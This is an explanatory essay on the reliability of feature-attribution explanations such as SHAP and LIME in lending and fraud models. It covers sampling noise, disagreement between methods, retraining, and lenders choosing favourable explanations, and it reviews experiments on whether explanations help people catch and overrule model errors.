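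*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 features inside a neural network with the effects of changing those features directly. The size of the SHAP values correlated with the size of the effects at about 0.26 to 0.28, but the SHAP values did not significantly predict the direction of the effects.

The theorem's proof covers only inputs that can change gradually, such as income or debt, and not yes-or-no inputs. But explanations can mislead about yes-or-no inputs too, as with the two loan formulas that had identical bars but different routes to approval.

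### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can still answer the officer's question by varying an input around the applicant's value and seeing how the output changes. For a single entry, such as a missed payment, one extra run without it is enough.

Questions about a range of values take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that tries n random values of an input and reports that the input matters if the score moves enough in any of the runs. It never raises a false alarm, and the chance that it detects an input that matters is

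1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the range tested, ε is the smallest movement of the score that counts as mattering, and L is the most that the score can change per unit of input. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a smallest movement of 0.01, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten of them, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. That is affordable for most loan models but not for a large network with thousands of inputs.

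A direct test needs a specific question, and an attribution chart may help the officer find one. Zhou and colleagues use the example of a network that looks for cancer in X-ray images and has learned to recognise one hospital's watermark. Anyone who suspects the watermark can compare images with and without it, but nobody can list every such artefact in advance. So a chart can still give the officer leads, which he then checks by running the model. This fails when the chart shows a small bar for something that matters, because he will not think to check it.

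A loan file is small enough that testers can remove every field in turn instead of using the chart to choose which ones to remove. If the file has 40 fields, removing each one takes 40 runs, and removing every pair takes another 780. Testers would miss the delinquency that both bureaus reported if they removed only one field at a time, because the other bureau's report would remain, but they would find it by removing pairs.

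## Why one decision can receive several different explanations

Two analysts can use standard tools correctly to explain the same loan refusal and still give the loan officer different main reasons. Their tools may draw different random samples or compute different quantities. The lender may have retrained its model between the two analyses. And if the lender had chosen another model of similar accuracy, that model might have refused the applicant for a different reason. Distinguishing these four causes is useful because a remedy for one usually leaves the others in place.

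### Random sampling within one method

Many SHAP tools fill in missing inputs from a random sample of past applicants, often about 100. If two bars are nearly the same length, a new sample can change which is longer. In the two-input loan example, a sample of ten past applicants usually gives debt the longer bar, but a sample with five clean files, two with high debt only and three with both problems gives missed payments 1.6 and debt 1.5.

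Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the applicant fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a new sample of 100. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, with a neural network as the model, two runs ranked different inputs first in 42.9% of comparisons. On a smaller German credit dataset, the top input stayed the same in about 96% of runs. Even there, two charts for the same confident refusal had no top-three inputs in common. The first highlighted the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and the second highlighted savings, the checking account and credit history.

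All of these runs looked stable by the usual measure of distance between two sets of bars, because the lengths hardly changed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports the reverse, in that grouping ages into bands changed SHAP's bar for age by more than its sampling noise in all six test conditions, yet the top three inputs stayed the same. Someone who reads a chart from the top down needs to know how stable the order is, which a measure of the lengths doesn't show.

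This noise is avoidable for some models. Tree SHAP with a fixed comparison set uses no random numbers, so it gives the same bars every time.

### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the second cause in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen methods disagree. Most compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. They ignored differences in bar length, since LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales.

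The researchers then compared six methods, taking enough samples that more would barely have changed the results, so sampling noise explains little of what they found. One test used a neural network trained on the records of US criminal defendants, with seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on the German loan data, which has 20 inputs. The methods agreed better on which five of the seven inputs mattered most, but this test is easy to pass because any two such lists share at least three inputs.

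*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found a similar pattern when it ranked the 17 inputs of a credit-risk model by SHAP and by LIME. The two top tens shared eight inputs, while two random top tens would share about six. The two methods agreed only weakly on the order of those eight, and home ownership, which LIME ranked first, was eleventh under SHAP.

*GRANITE* (2026) attributes differences between explanations of the same decision to how each method fills in missing inputs and how it credits interactions between inputs. On this account, two conflicting charts may both be correct answers to different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that both methods explain the same output and fill in missing inputs in the same way before concluding anything from a disagreement.

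Practitioners seem to have no settled way of choosing between conflicting explanations. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, and 36% had no way of resolving the disagreements. The remaining 14% suggested measuring faithfulness to the model, but faithfulness measures also conflict, so practitioners would still have to choose between them. When participants had to choose between two conflicting charts, about a third of their reasons were that one chart matched their intuition better, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

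### Retraining the same model

Training often involves random choices, such as which records are used to train each tree. A number called the random seed controls these choices, and changing it can produce a model that predicts about as well but relies more on some inputs and less on others.

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, measured the effect on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts from 2005. They trained 100 boosted-tree models to predict default in the following month, with the same settings and different seeds. Splitting categories into yes-or-no fields gave 79 inputs. For each model, they added up the absolute SHAP values of every input across the accounts and ranked the inputs by the total. They measured agreement with Kendall's W:

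W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings (100), n is the number of inputs (79), and S measures the spread of the inputs' rank totals around their average. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical, and the result was 0.9775.

The strongest and weakest inputs kept stable ranks across the 100 models, while the ranks of those in between varied. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. An indicator for using revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The stability at the bottom means little, because the input that always came last marked an eight-month payment delay in April. This applied to two accounts out of 30,000, so the input was almost useless to the trees. These rankings are for the whole portfolio. An input ranked in the middle overall may be the main reason for one person's refusal, and the study does not measure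 how stable that reason would be.

Uddin (2026), in *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, looked at single cases, using data on 590,540 card transactions. He explained the predictions of four kinds of fraud model for 2,000 of the transactions, then retrained each model twice with new seeds and repeated the explanations. For the three neural networks, he also repeated the explanations without retraining. The last two columns give rank correlations between the original and repeated explanations of the same transaction.

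| Model | W for overall rankings, three trainings | Retrained model | Same model, second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (reads a card's transactions in sequence) | 0.951 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Boosted trees | 0.907 | 0.93 | No random sampling |
| Transformer | 0.858 | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Graph network (links related transactions) | 0.826 | 0.79 to 0.82 | 0.99 |

Values of W from different studies are hard to compare because W depends on the number of rankings. For unrelated rankings, W averages 1/3 when there are three and 0.01 when there are a hundred. Converting W to the average correlation between two rankings changes the graph network's 0.826 to 0.74 and Lin and Wang's 0.9775 to 0.98.

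Retraining mattered more than sampling for all three neural networks. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite on their larger datasets, perhaps because they used a different SHAP method and 100 comparison cases rather than Uddin's 1,000. The definition of stability also matters. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026), an earlier version of the fraud study, reported a W of only 0.4962 for the LSTM, using another explanation method and resampled transactions instead of retrained models. Uddin has since revised the conclusion that the LSTM's explanations are unstable.

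A bank can't simply choose the model with the steadiest explanations, either. The LSTM was the weakest of the four at detecting fraud.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

In the earlier example of two credit bureaus that always report the same debts, one model could use only the first bureau's field and another only the second's. The two models would make identical decisions, but faithful explanations of them would cite different fields.

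Models can also differ in the patterns they are able to represent. A linear model gives missed payments the same weight for everyone, while trees can give them more weight when debt is high. If missed payments really do matter more when debt is high, training on more data will not remove this difference between the models.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression (a linear model) on each of 24 datasets, and kept only the cases where all five made the same prediction. Across 93,510 comparisons between two models, the rank correlation of their SHAP values was below 0.5 in 35.4%, and their top three inputs differed by at least one in 76.8%. For 200 people in an income dataset, boosted trees relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and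 age. A fairness check based on the top three inputs would flag sex in the logistic regression but not in the boosted trees.

These figures probably overstate how much depends on the choice of model alone. The models were not quite "equally accurate", since logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy and the tree models about 82%. Average agreement was 0.261 higher between two tree models than between a tree model and the regression, but some of this gap may come from the explanation methods, because the study used Tree SHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the regression. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for both on five of the datasets, the gap shrank to 0.078. He attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, which hides some differences between models.

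An officer reviewing a refusal needs only the deployed model's reason, because that is the model he has to overrule. Explanations from other models are useful to a validator or auditor who wants to know how much of the stated reason is due to the lender's choice of model.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

A lender under review often chooses the explanation method, and even small choices in the method can change the explanation. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated refused applicants and compared each with approved applicants whose risk was just below the threshold. Narrowing the comparison to the approved applicants whom the model treated as most similar changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%.

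They show the effect on one refused applicant, chosen because the change was unusually large. The applicant had a recent serious delinquency and had used 53% of the available credit. The first comparison group had also used 53% on average, but nearly half had no late accounts, so delinquency got a bar of 1.87 and credit use got −0.07. Everyone in the second group had a late account, and they had used 27% of their credit on average. Compared with this group, credit use got the largest bar, at 1.14, and delinquency fell to 0.61.

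A lender that wants to draw attention away from a disputed late payment could pick the second group. An auditor who checked the calculation would find no error, and US rules allow creditors to select reasons in different ways, as Shanklin and colleagues point out. A lender could also exploit sampling noise by rerunning the explanation tool until an awkward input drops off the chart. If that input reaches the top three in 70% of runs, five independent runs have an 83% chance of producing at least one chart without it (1 − 0.7⁵). An analyst who reruns the tool until the chart looks sensible makes the same kind of selection, even when acting in good faith. Researchers have also deliberately constructed misleading explanations.

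### What the remedies remove

| Remedy | Sampling noise | Different methods or comparison groups | Retraining | Equally accurate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average repeated runs | Shrinks it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Report the spread across runs | Shows it | Shows it only if the runs vary the method | Shows it only if the runs include retrained models | Shows it only if the runs include other models |
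| Fix the method in advance | No effect | Removes the choice after the result is known | No effect | No effect |
| Show explanations from several methods | No effect | Shows it | No effect | No effect |

Averaging works well against sampling noise because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so 100 runs cut it to a tenth. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to generate one explanation for each of 9,000 borrowers, or roughly ten seconds per explanation. At that rate, averaging 100 runs for one disputed refusal would take about 16 minutes, which is practical for a single file but not for every applicant.

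Methods that use less computation to keep charts consistent between runs can mislead. Hwang and colleagues tried replacing the random sample with a few typical profiles. Repeated runs then agreed closely, but in 78% to 90% of comparisons on the larger credit dataset, the top three differed substantially from those computed with the full training data. Fixing the random seed also makes runs agree, but only because each run draws the same sample.

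Averaging explanations over retrained or alternative models is a mistake if the purpose is to overrule one decision. In the example with two bureaus, averaging would divide the importance between the two fields, although the model that refused the applicant used only one. An officer could then correct an entry that had no effect on the decision.

Reporting uncertainty is more honest than printing one chart. An officer who reads "Missed payments came first in 70 of 100 runs" can see that the second reason needs checking too. But the spread reflects only what varied between runs. A hundred runs against the same comparison group may agree almost perfectly even if another group would reverse the order of the reasons. To measure differences between models, Thackshanaramana proposes a score that averages the rank correlation of their explanations for one case. When the score was above 0.7, a further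 model's explanation agreed 89.2% of the time, and when it was below 0.5, only 34.1%. A low score shows that other models would give other reasons, but the deployed model's explanation may still be true.

If a written rule fixes the explanation method, comparison group, output and number of samples in advance, a lender cannot produce several charts and pick the most favourable. A lender that writes the rule itself can still choose favourable settings beforehand, so the validator or auditor should help choose them.

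Showing several explanations leaves the reader to choose between them, and participants in Krishna and colleagues' study often chose by intuition. Labelling each chart with the comparison it makes, such as "compared with all applicants just below the threshold" or "compared with those who also had late payments", helps an officer use both.

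## What people do when they are shown an explanation

Most experiments on whether explanations help people overrule a model only report how often the final decisions are right. That figure can stay the same even when people catch many more or many fewer of the model's mistakes.

### Counting overrides

Suppose a model makes 100 decisions, each with two possible outcomes, and gets 80 right. A reviewer checks all 100, once with only the model's output and once with explanations as well.

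| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors overridden (out of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Correct outputs overridden (out of 80) | 8 | 2 |
| Final decisions that are right (out of 100) | 82 | 82 |
| Share of errors caught | 50% | 20% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 56% | 67% |

Final accuracy is 82% both times (80 + 10 − 8 and 80 + 4 − 2), so an experiment that measured only accuracy would find no effect. But the reviewer now lets 16 errors through instead of 10. A manager who checked only her overrides would think she had improved, because a larger share of them were right.

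Whether the change is harmful depends on what the errors cost. The earlier lender earns £1,500 on a repaid loan and loses £6,000 on a bad one. If the 100 decisions are approvals, each error is a loan that will go bad. The reviewer's overrides then gain the lender £48,000 without explanations (10 × 6,000 − 8 × 1,500) and only £21,000 with them. If the decisions are refusals, each error is an applicant who would have repaid, and each wrong override is a bad loan. Her overrides then lose the lender £33,000 without explanations and £6,000 with them. So the explanations cost the lender £27,000 if the decisions are approvals and save it £27,000 if they are refusals, although accuracy is the same with and without them. Applicants who would have repaid do worse with explanations in the second case, because 16 of them stay refused instead of 10.

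It also matters whether a reviewer has become more reluctant to override or worse at telling errors from correct outputs. Subtracting the share of correct outputs she overrides from the share of errors she overrides gives a simple check. Someone who accepts everything scores zero, and someone who tosses a coin also scores zero on average. With explanations, this reviewer overrides less of both, and her score falls from 40 points (50% − 10%) to 17.5 (20% − 2.5%), so she has become both more reluctant and less discerning.

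### The average effect on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people made classification decisions that were either right or wrong, and different groups got different kinds of help. Haag measured effects in standard deviations, dividing the difference between two groups' average accuracy by the typical spread between people.

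| Risk of bias in the studies | AI with explanations, compared with no help | AI with explanations, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Low | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| High | No studies | 0.28 |

The first comparison covers about 4,600 participants and the second about 7,700. If people's accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points, 0.52 would be a gain of about five points and 0.09 a gain of about one. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's answer, so a vendor that compares its explained system with unaided staff is mostly measuring the effect of that answer.

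The small gain over AI alone is less certain when study quality is taken into account. Haag rated 17 studies as having a low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns and 4 as high-risk. Commonly, researchers did not describe how they had assigned people to groups, or dropped more than a tenth of the participants from the analysis. Compared with AI alone, explanations appeared to help most in the high-risk studies, and in the low-risk studies the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.15). This pattern does not appear when explanations are compared with no help.

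The kind of explanation made no significant difference either. Feature attributions scored 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a larger meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions that found no significant improvement from explanations.

Haag's analysis covers accuracy, not the share of errors people caught. By that measure, the effect on the reviewer in the example above would be zero, although she went from catching half the errors to catching a fifth. An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing or that they make people agree with the model more often, whether it is right or wrong.

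### More agreement with the model

Some experiments find that explanations increase agreement with an AI's recommendations. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage innovations. One group worked without AI, another saw an AI's recommendations, and a third saw the recommendations with a written rationale. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. Adding the rationale made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions.

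Lane and colleagues found that evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, and that the effect was strongest when they rejected an idea. This is a problem because wrong rejections usually stay hidden, as when a lender refuses a loan that the applicant would have repaid. They also report some evidence that the rationales led people to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential.

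An explanation can also increase overrides without making them better. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to work out someone's occupation from a short biography, with help from an AI that highlighted the words it had relied on. People overrode the AI more often when the highlighted words were gendered, but they did not get better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones. A gendered word is a poor basis for guessing an occupation, but the guess may still be right. A loan officer might have good legal reasons to overrule even an accurate prediction if it rests on a forbidden characteristic, so accuracy is not the only standard for such overrides.

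Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations from language models on people who could not easily check the answers. They gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw different material alongside the answers. The last column below is the first figure minus the second, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

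| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| R1's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people in all four groups that saw explanations told right answers from wrong ones better than people who saw only the answer. The answer-only group also had the highest share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls false trust, at 47.3%. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, which is a stronger conclusion than their figures support.

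The paper's warning is better supported when it comes to catching errors. People who read the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who read nothing, but they accepted just as many wrong ones. People who read a one-sided argument accepted slightly more wrong answers. The share of wrong answers accepted was about seven points lower among people who read arguments for and against, which is the most promising result in the table. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

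### Correct explanations and what people learn from them

Perhaps explanations rarely help people find errors because they are not faithful enough. Baer and colleagues tested this by varying how correct an explanation was. They showed 200 people wavy curves and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would put each curve in class A or class B. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained an added peak or valley, and random peaks and valleys elsewhere disguised that stretch. A heatmap marked the stretch that the AI had supposedly used. For one group the heatmap was in exactly the right place, and for the others it overlapped the right place by 85%, 70% or 55%.

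After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without it. They were right 69% of the time with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would have given 50%. Faithfulness mattered, but unevenly. People learned almost nothing from heatmaps with 70% overlap, and making them worse hardly changed the result. It is unclear from the study whether the drop from 100% to 85% was real. A developer who raised a tool's overlap from 55% to 70% could report a better score, but with little benefit to users.

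Even the fully correct heatmaps, which showed people where to look but not what pattern the AI used, helped only some of them. Of the 51 participants who saw these heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 cases correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern.

Language models' explanations of their own answers did better in a similar test. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a changed version. People predicted better when they could also read GPT-4's explanation. When other language models made the predictions, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Step-by-step reasoning was no more useful than a justification written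 after the answer.

The difference from the heatmaps is not surprising, because a written explanation can contain a rule that applies to the next case, while readers of a heatmap have to find the rule themselves. For example, one question in the dataset asks whether Aristotle used a laptop. If a model's explanation is that he lived more than 2,000 years before the first laptop, a reader can guess its answer to the same question about Plato.

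Both experiments tested whether people could predict the model, not whether they could overrule it. Being able to predict the model's behaviour still helps a validator choose which groups of applicants to test.

### Tasks where an explanation can add something

Studies disagree partly because their tasks differ. Guo and colleagues start from a proof that an explanation computed from a file and the model's output adds no information to them. A perfect reasoner would therefore gain nothing from it. Explanations can only help because people fail to use all the information they have, so the possible gain depends on how much they leave unused.

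To find that amount, the researcher estimates three scores: the best score anyone could reach with the information in the files, the score people reach without explanations, and the score they reach with them. Suppose the best possible result on the 100 decisions above is 90 right. The reviewer gets 82 right on her own, so explanations can add at most eight. If the best possible result were 83, they could add at most one, and a study that found no effect would be weak evidence about the quality of the explanations. The full method also estimates how much an ideal reasoner could learn from people's own decisions.

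Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without explanations. Highlighting the words that LIME picked out raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing two similar reviews raised it by 8 points. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. They could already do this well, and explanations changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 points.

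Another group in the hotel experiment saw randomly highlighted words, and their accuracy rose by 7 points. Random highlights cannot show what the model relied on, but they may have made people read more carefully or follow the AI more readily. Following it would raise accuracy if the AI was better at the task than they were. Most of the gain from the LIME highlights may therefore have had nothing to do with which words were highlighted. This result is a real counterpart to Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, in which unfaithful highlights improve people's decisions.

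Credit scoring probably resembles the hotel reviews more than the product reviews, because officers have little basis for estimating risk themselves. An explanation could therefore help them a lot, but they would have few ways to notice when it is wrong.

Several experiments have found that explanations can reduce overreliance, and the effort needed to check the AI seems to be important. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how much effort it took to check the AI and how much people stood to gain. When a maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers than they did without one. The explanation made little difference on easy mazes, which people could solve themselves.

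Some explanations of loan decisions are as easy to check as a path through a maze. If a chart shows that two missed payments led to a refusal, the loan officer can check the credit bureau's record to see whose payments they were. But if the chart shows that the main reason was a short time in the current job, the officer would need data on hundreds of borrowers to know whether the model gives that factor the right weight.

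Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued more generally that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues reject this as too narrow, because an explanation can also help people use other information better, for example by indicating that the model is unreliable in cases like this one. The missed payments example fits their account. The bar in the chart shows the officer which record to open, though it does not prove that the refusal is wrong. The bar helps only if he looks at it and has a record to open.

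### Explanations that people do not read

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident that people can pay little attention to explanations. They asked participants to predict from a student's records whether the student would graduate or drop out. Each participant did this for 15 students, making a first choice, seeing the AI's suggestion and then making a final choice. Depending on the group, the suggestion came either alone or with an explanation in the form of highlighted entries in the student's data, a bar chart or a text.

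To check who was paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. 87% of the participants who saw this explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. Even the fastest decisions were about as accurate as the slow ones, so people were not simply clicking through.

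The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everybody's first choice. People generally spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. This is a sensible way to save time, but it made them least likely to read the explanation when they and the AI had made the same mistake. An officer who already thinks an applicant looks risky has little reason to study the chart behind her refusal, so he will not notice the stranger's missed payment in it.

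When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could therefore distinguish good suggestions from bad ones somewhat, but they still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the AI contradicted it. Their final choices were right 72.3% of the time, up from 65.5% before they saw the suggestions but slightly below the 73% they would have reached by accepting every suggestion.

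### Explanations as a sign of competence

People who do look at an explanation may take its existence or style as evidence that the system is competent. In the student experiment, the highlights, the bar chart and the text all showed how much each entry had counted, yet the text and the bar chart made people much more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read a text switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). Spillner and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and some of these subgroups are small, so the exact figures may not hold up.

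Palod and colleagues found a similar effect in how people rated explanations. Participants said the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning. But another model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided arguments afterwards to defend R1's answers. When participants found R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted its answer 86.7% of the time, although half of R1's answers in the experiment were wrong. Evaluators in the field experiment on innovations also agreed more with rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria.

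An explanation can make people more careful and more trusting at the same time. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. All of them got advice from a model, and about half also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers counted how often people abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice, a common measure of automation bias.

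The explanations made the system seem more transparent. Perceived transparency was directly associated with following wrong advice less often. But people who found the system transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with following wrong advice more often. The researchers found no comparable effects for correct advice. They randomly assigned the explanations but could not assign the attitudes, so the experiment cannot prove that trust caused the mistakes. People who are inclined to trust computers might also be inclined to call them transparent.

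A bank officer who thinks the model is responsible for the decision has less reason to spend ten minutes on the phone with the credit bureau. An explanation addressed to him can strengthen that impression by presenting the model as a colleague who has already thought the case through.

### Conclusions that the explanation does not support

A person may read an explanation carefully, understand what it shows and still draw a false conclusion from it. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this with a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning. Four thought the bars of an attribution chart showed which way to change an input. One reasoned that three features had counted against the applicant, so their values must be too low and should go up. The chart does not show this.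 In the earlier example, two models had the same bar but responded to a repayment in opposite ways. Seven of the nine also assumed that the inputs in the smallest counterfactual change had mattered most to the original score.

The researchers then tested 316 people online. Each saw either attribution charts or curves that show how an applicant's score would change if one input varied. They answered ten questions. Four could be answered from the explanation, and the right response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". People with only an attribution chart got 67.6% of the answerable questions right but recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. People with the curves recognised 16.4% of the unanswerable ones.

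Seeing more explanations did not reliably help. When the interviewees saw all three kinds side by side, some misread one chart and used another to confirm the mistake. One noticed that an input was at the peak of its curve and did not appear in the smallest counterfactual change, and took the agreement between the two charts as proof that the input had helped the applicant. A bank that shows its officers several charts in order to be open about where the charts disagree could therefore make the officers more confident in a mistake.

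A chatbot that explained what a chart could not show helped. After practising with it, people recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions about attribution charts and 34.3% of those about the curves. When the chatbot also supplied an explanation that could answer their question, they recognised 65.7% and 60.6%, although they did not have the chatbot during the test. They still missed at least a third of the unanswerable questions about each type of chart.

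People are also poor judges of whether they have understood. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with the curves and heatmaps, 59% of participants shown correct heatmaps said they understood how the AI worked. At 70% overlap, 40% still said so, and at 55% overlap, 37% did, though both groups' predictions were little better than guesses. A bank that asks its officers whether a new display is clear will learn whether they like it, but little about whether they read it correctly.

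### From online participants to professionals

Most of these results come from people recruited online for a short task. In the student experiment, the average participant was 28 years old, more than a third were students, and none had professional expertise in student support. In the credit experiment, 81% said they were less than moderately familiar with applying for a credit limit. Such samples are reasonable stand-ins for refused applicants, but more doubtful ones for loan officers and fraud analysts.

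The biggest difference is that professionals may be able to check the answer. In the experiment with exam problems, people who said they knew the solution correctly judged R1's answers, shown without an explanation, 80% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who could not solve the problem. These figures rest on small numbers, but an expert who knows the subject may need no explanation to spot an error. Familiarity with AI seems to help less. When the task was to judge students' dropout risks, which was equally new to everyone, participants with experience of AI followed wrong advice less often than the others (32.3% against 40.2%), but they also followed right advice slightly less often (47.1% against 51.0%). They were more sceptical of advice in general and only a little better at telling right advice from wrong.

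Other differences make the experiments easier than real work. Researchers need plenty of errors to study, so half of the exam answers were wrong, as were 4 of the 15 suggestions about students. A fraud analyst or loan officer may review many files without coming across a mistake, and probably becomes less watchful. Real mistakes may also be harder to spot. The model in the car-price experiment was right 98% of the time, and its few errors were so hard to detect that Matschak and colleagues altered some of the input data to create clearer ones.

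In another respect, the experiments are harder than real work, because participants in the online studies had to judge only from what was on the screen. A loan officer can open the bureau's record, call an employer or ask the applicant. An explanation is most useful to him when it helps him choose which of these to do. An experiment without outside records cannot measure that benefit, which could be considerable, at least when a file contains wrong entries.

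*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments with 149 German estate agents, who predicted the asking prices of flats, and 200 finance and insurance professionals, who predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. They could make each prediction themselves or hand it to an AI. Some first saw SHAP charts of how the AI generally used each input, with three examples. They judged their own abilities more accurately than the other participants, handed over more cases and chose better which ones to hand over. The effect appeared mainly when the charts showed that the AI's reasoning differed from their own, which reduced their overconfidence.

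This is the best evidence here that explanations can help experienced people, but the participants were not deciding whether to override the AI. They had to choose before they saw its prediction, so they could not catch a mistake in it. An officer who learns from such charts that he misjudges new customers may sensibly leave those cases to the model. If the model then confuses one of those customers with a stranger of the same name, he will be less inclined to question the result.

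## Whether intervention needs an explanation, and what else it needs

Explanations often fail to help people catch a model's mistakes, so perhaps people can intervene without them. Some philosophers think a lender may rely on any model that has proved accurate enough in tests. Others object that people must be able to contest decisions about themselves, or that opaque models lead to worse decisions when people have to work with them.

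### The case for relying on accuracy

Most arguments for putting accuracy before explanation come from medicine. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out several before criticising them. Alex London points out that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. If hospitals preferred a less accurate model because they could explain it, more patients would go undiagnosed. Durán and Jongsma hold that a reliable process justifies belief in its results, but they require more than a high test score. A model that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not meet their standard, because experts know that faces don't indicate criminality. Krishnan argues that developers can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without explaining any individual outcome.

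Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish the reason that moved somebody to act from the reason that justifies the act. An appeals judge checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not whether they were what really moved the trial judge. In their view, post-hoc tools are meant to supply the reason that moved the system but cannot, while a refused borrower has a right to the reason that justifies the decision. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

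These arguments do not apply well to overruling a loan refusal. A drug trial follows patients who did not get the drug as well as those who did, but a lender sees repayments only from people it approved. So the model's accuracy on refused applicants, whose cases the officer has to review, is largely a guess. Even an officer who knew that the model got 80 out of 100 decisions right would still have to find the 20 it got wrong. London's argument is about whether to use a model at all, rather than which of its decisions to overrule.

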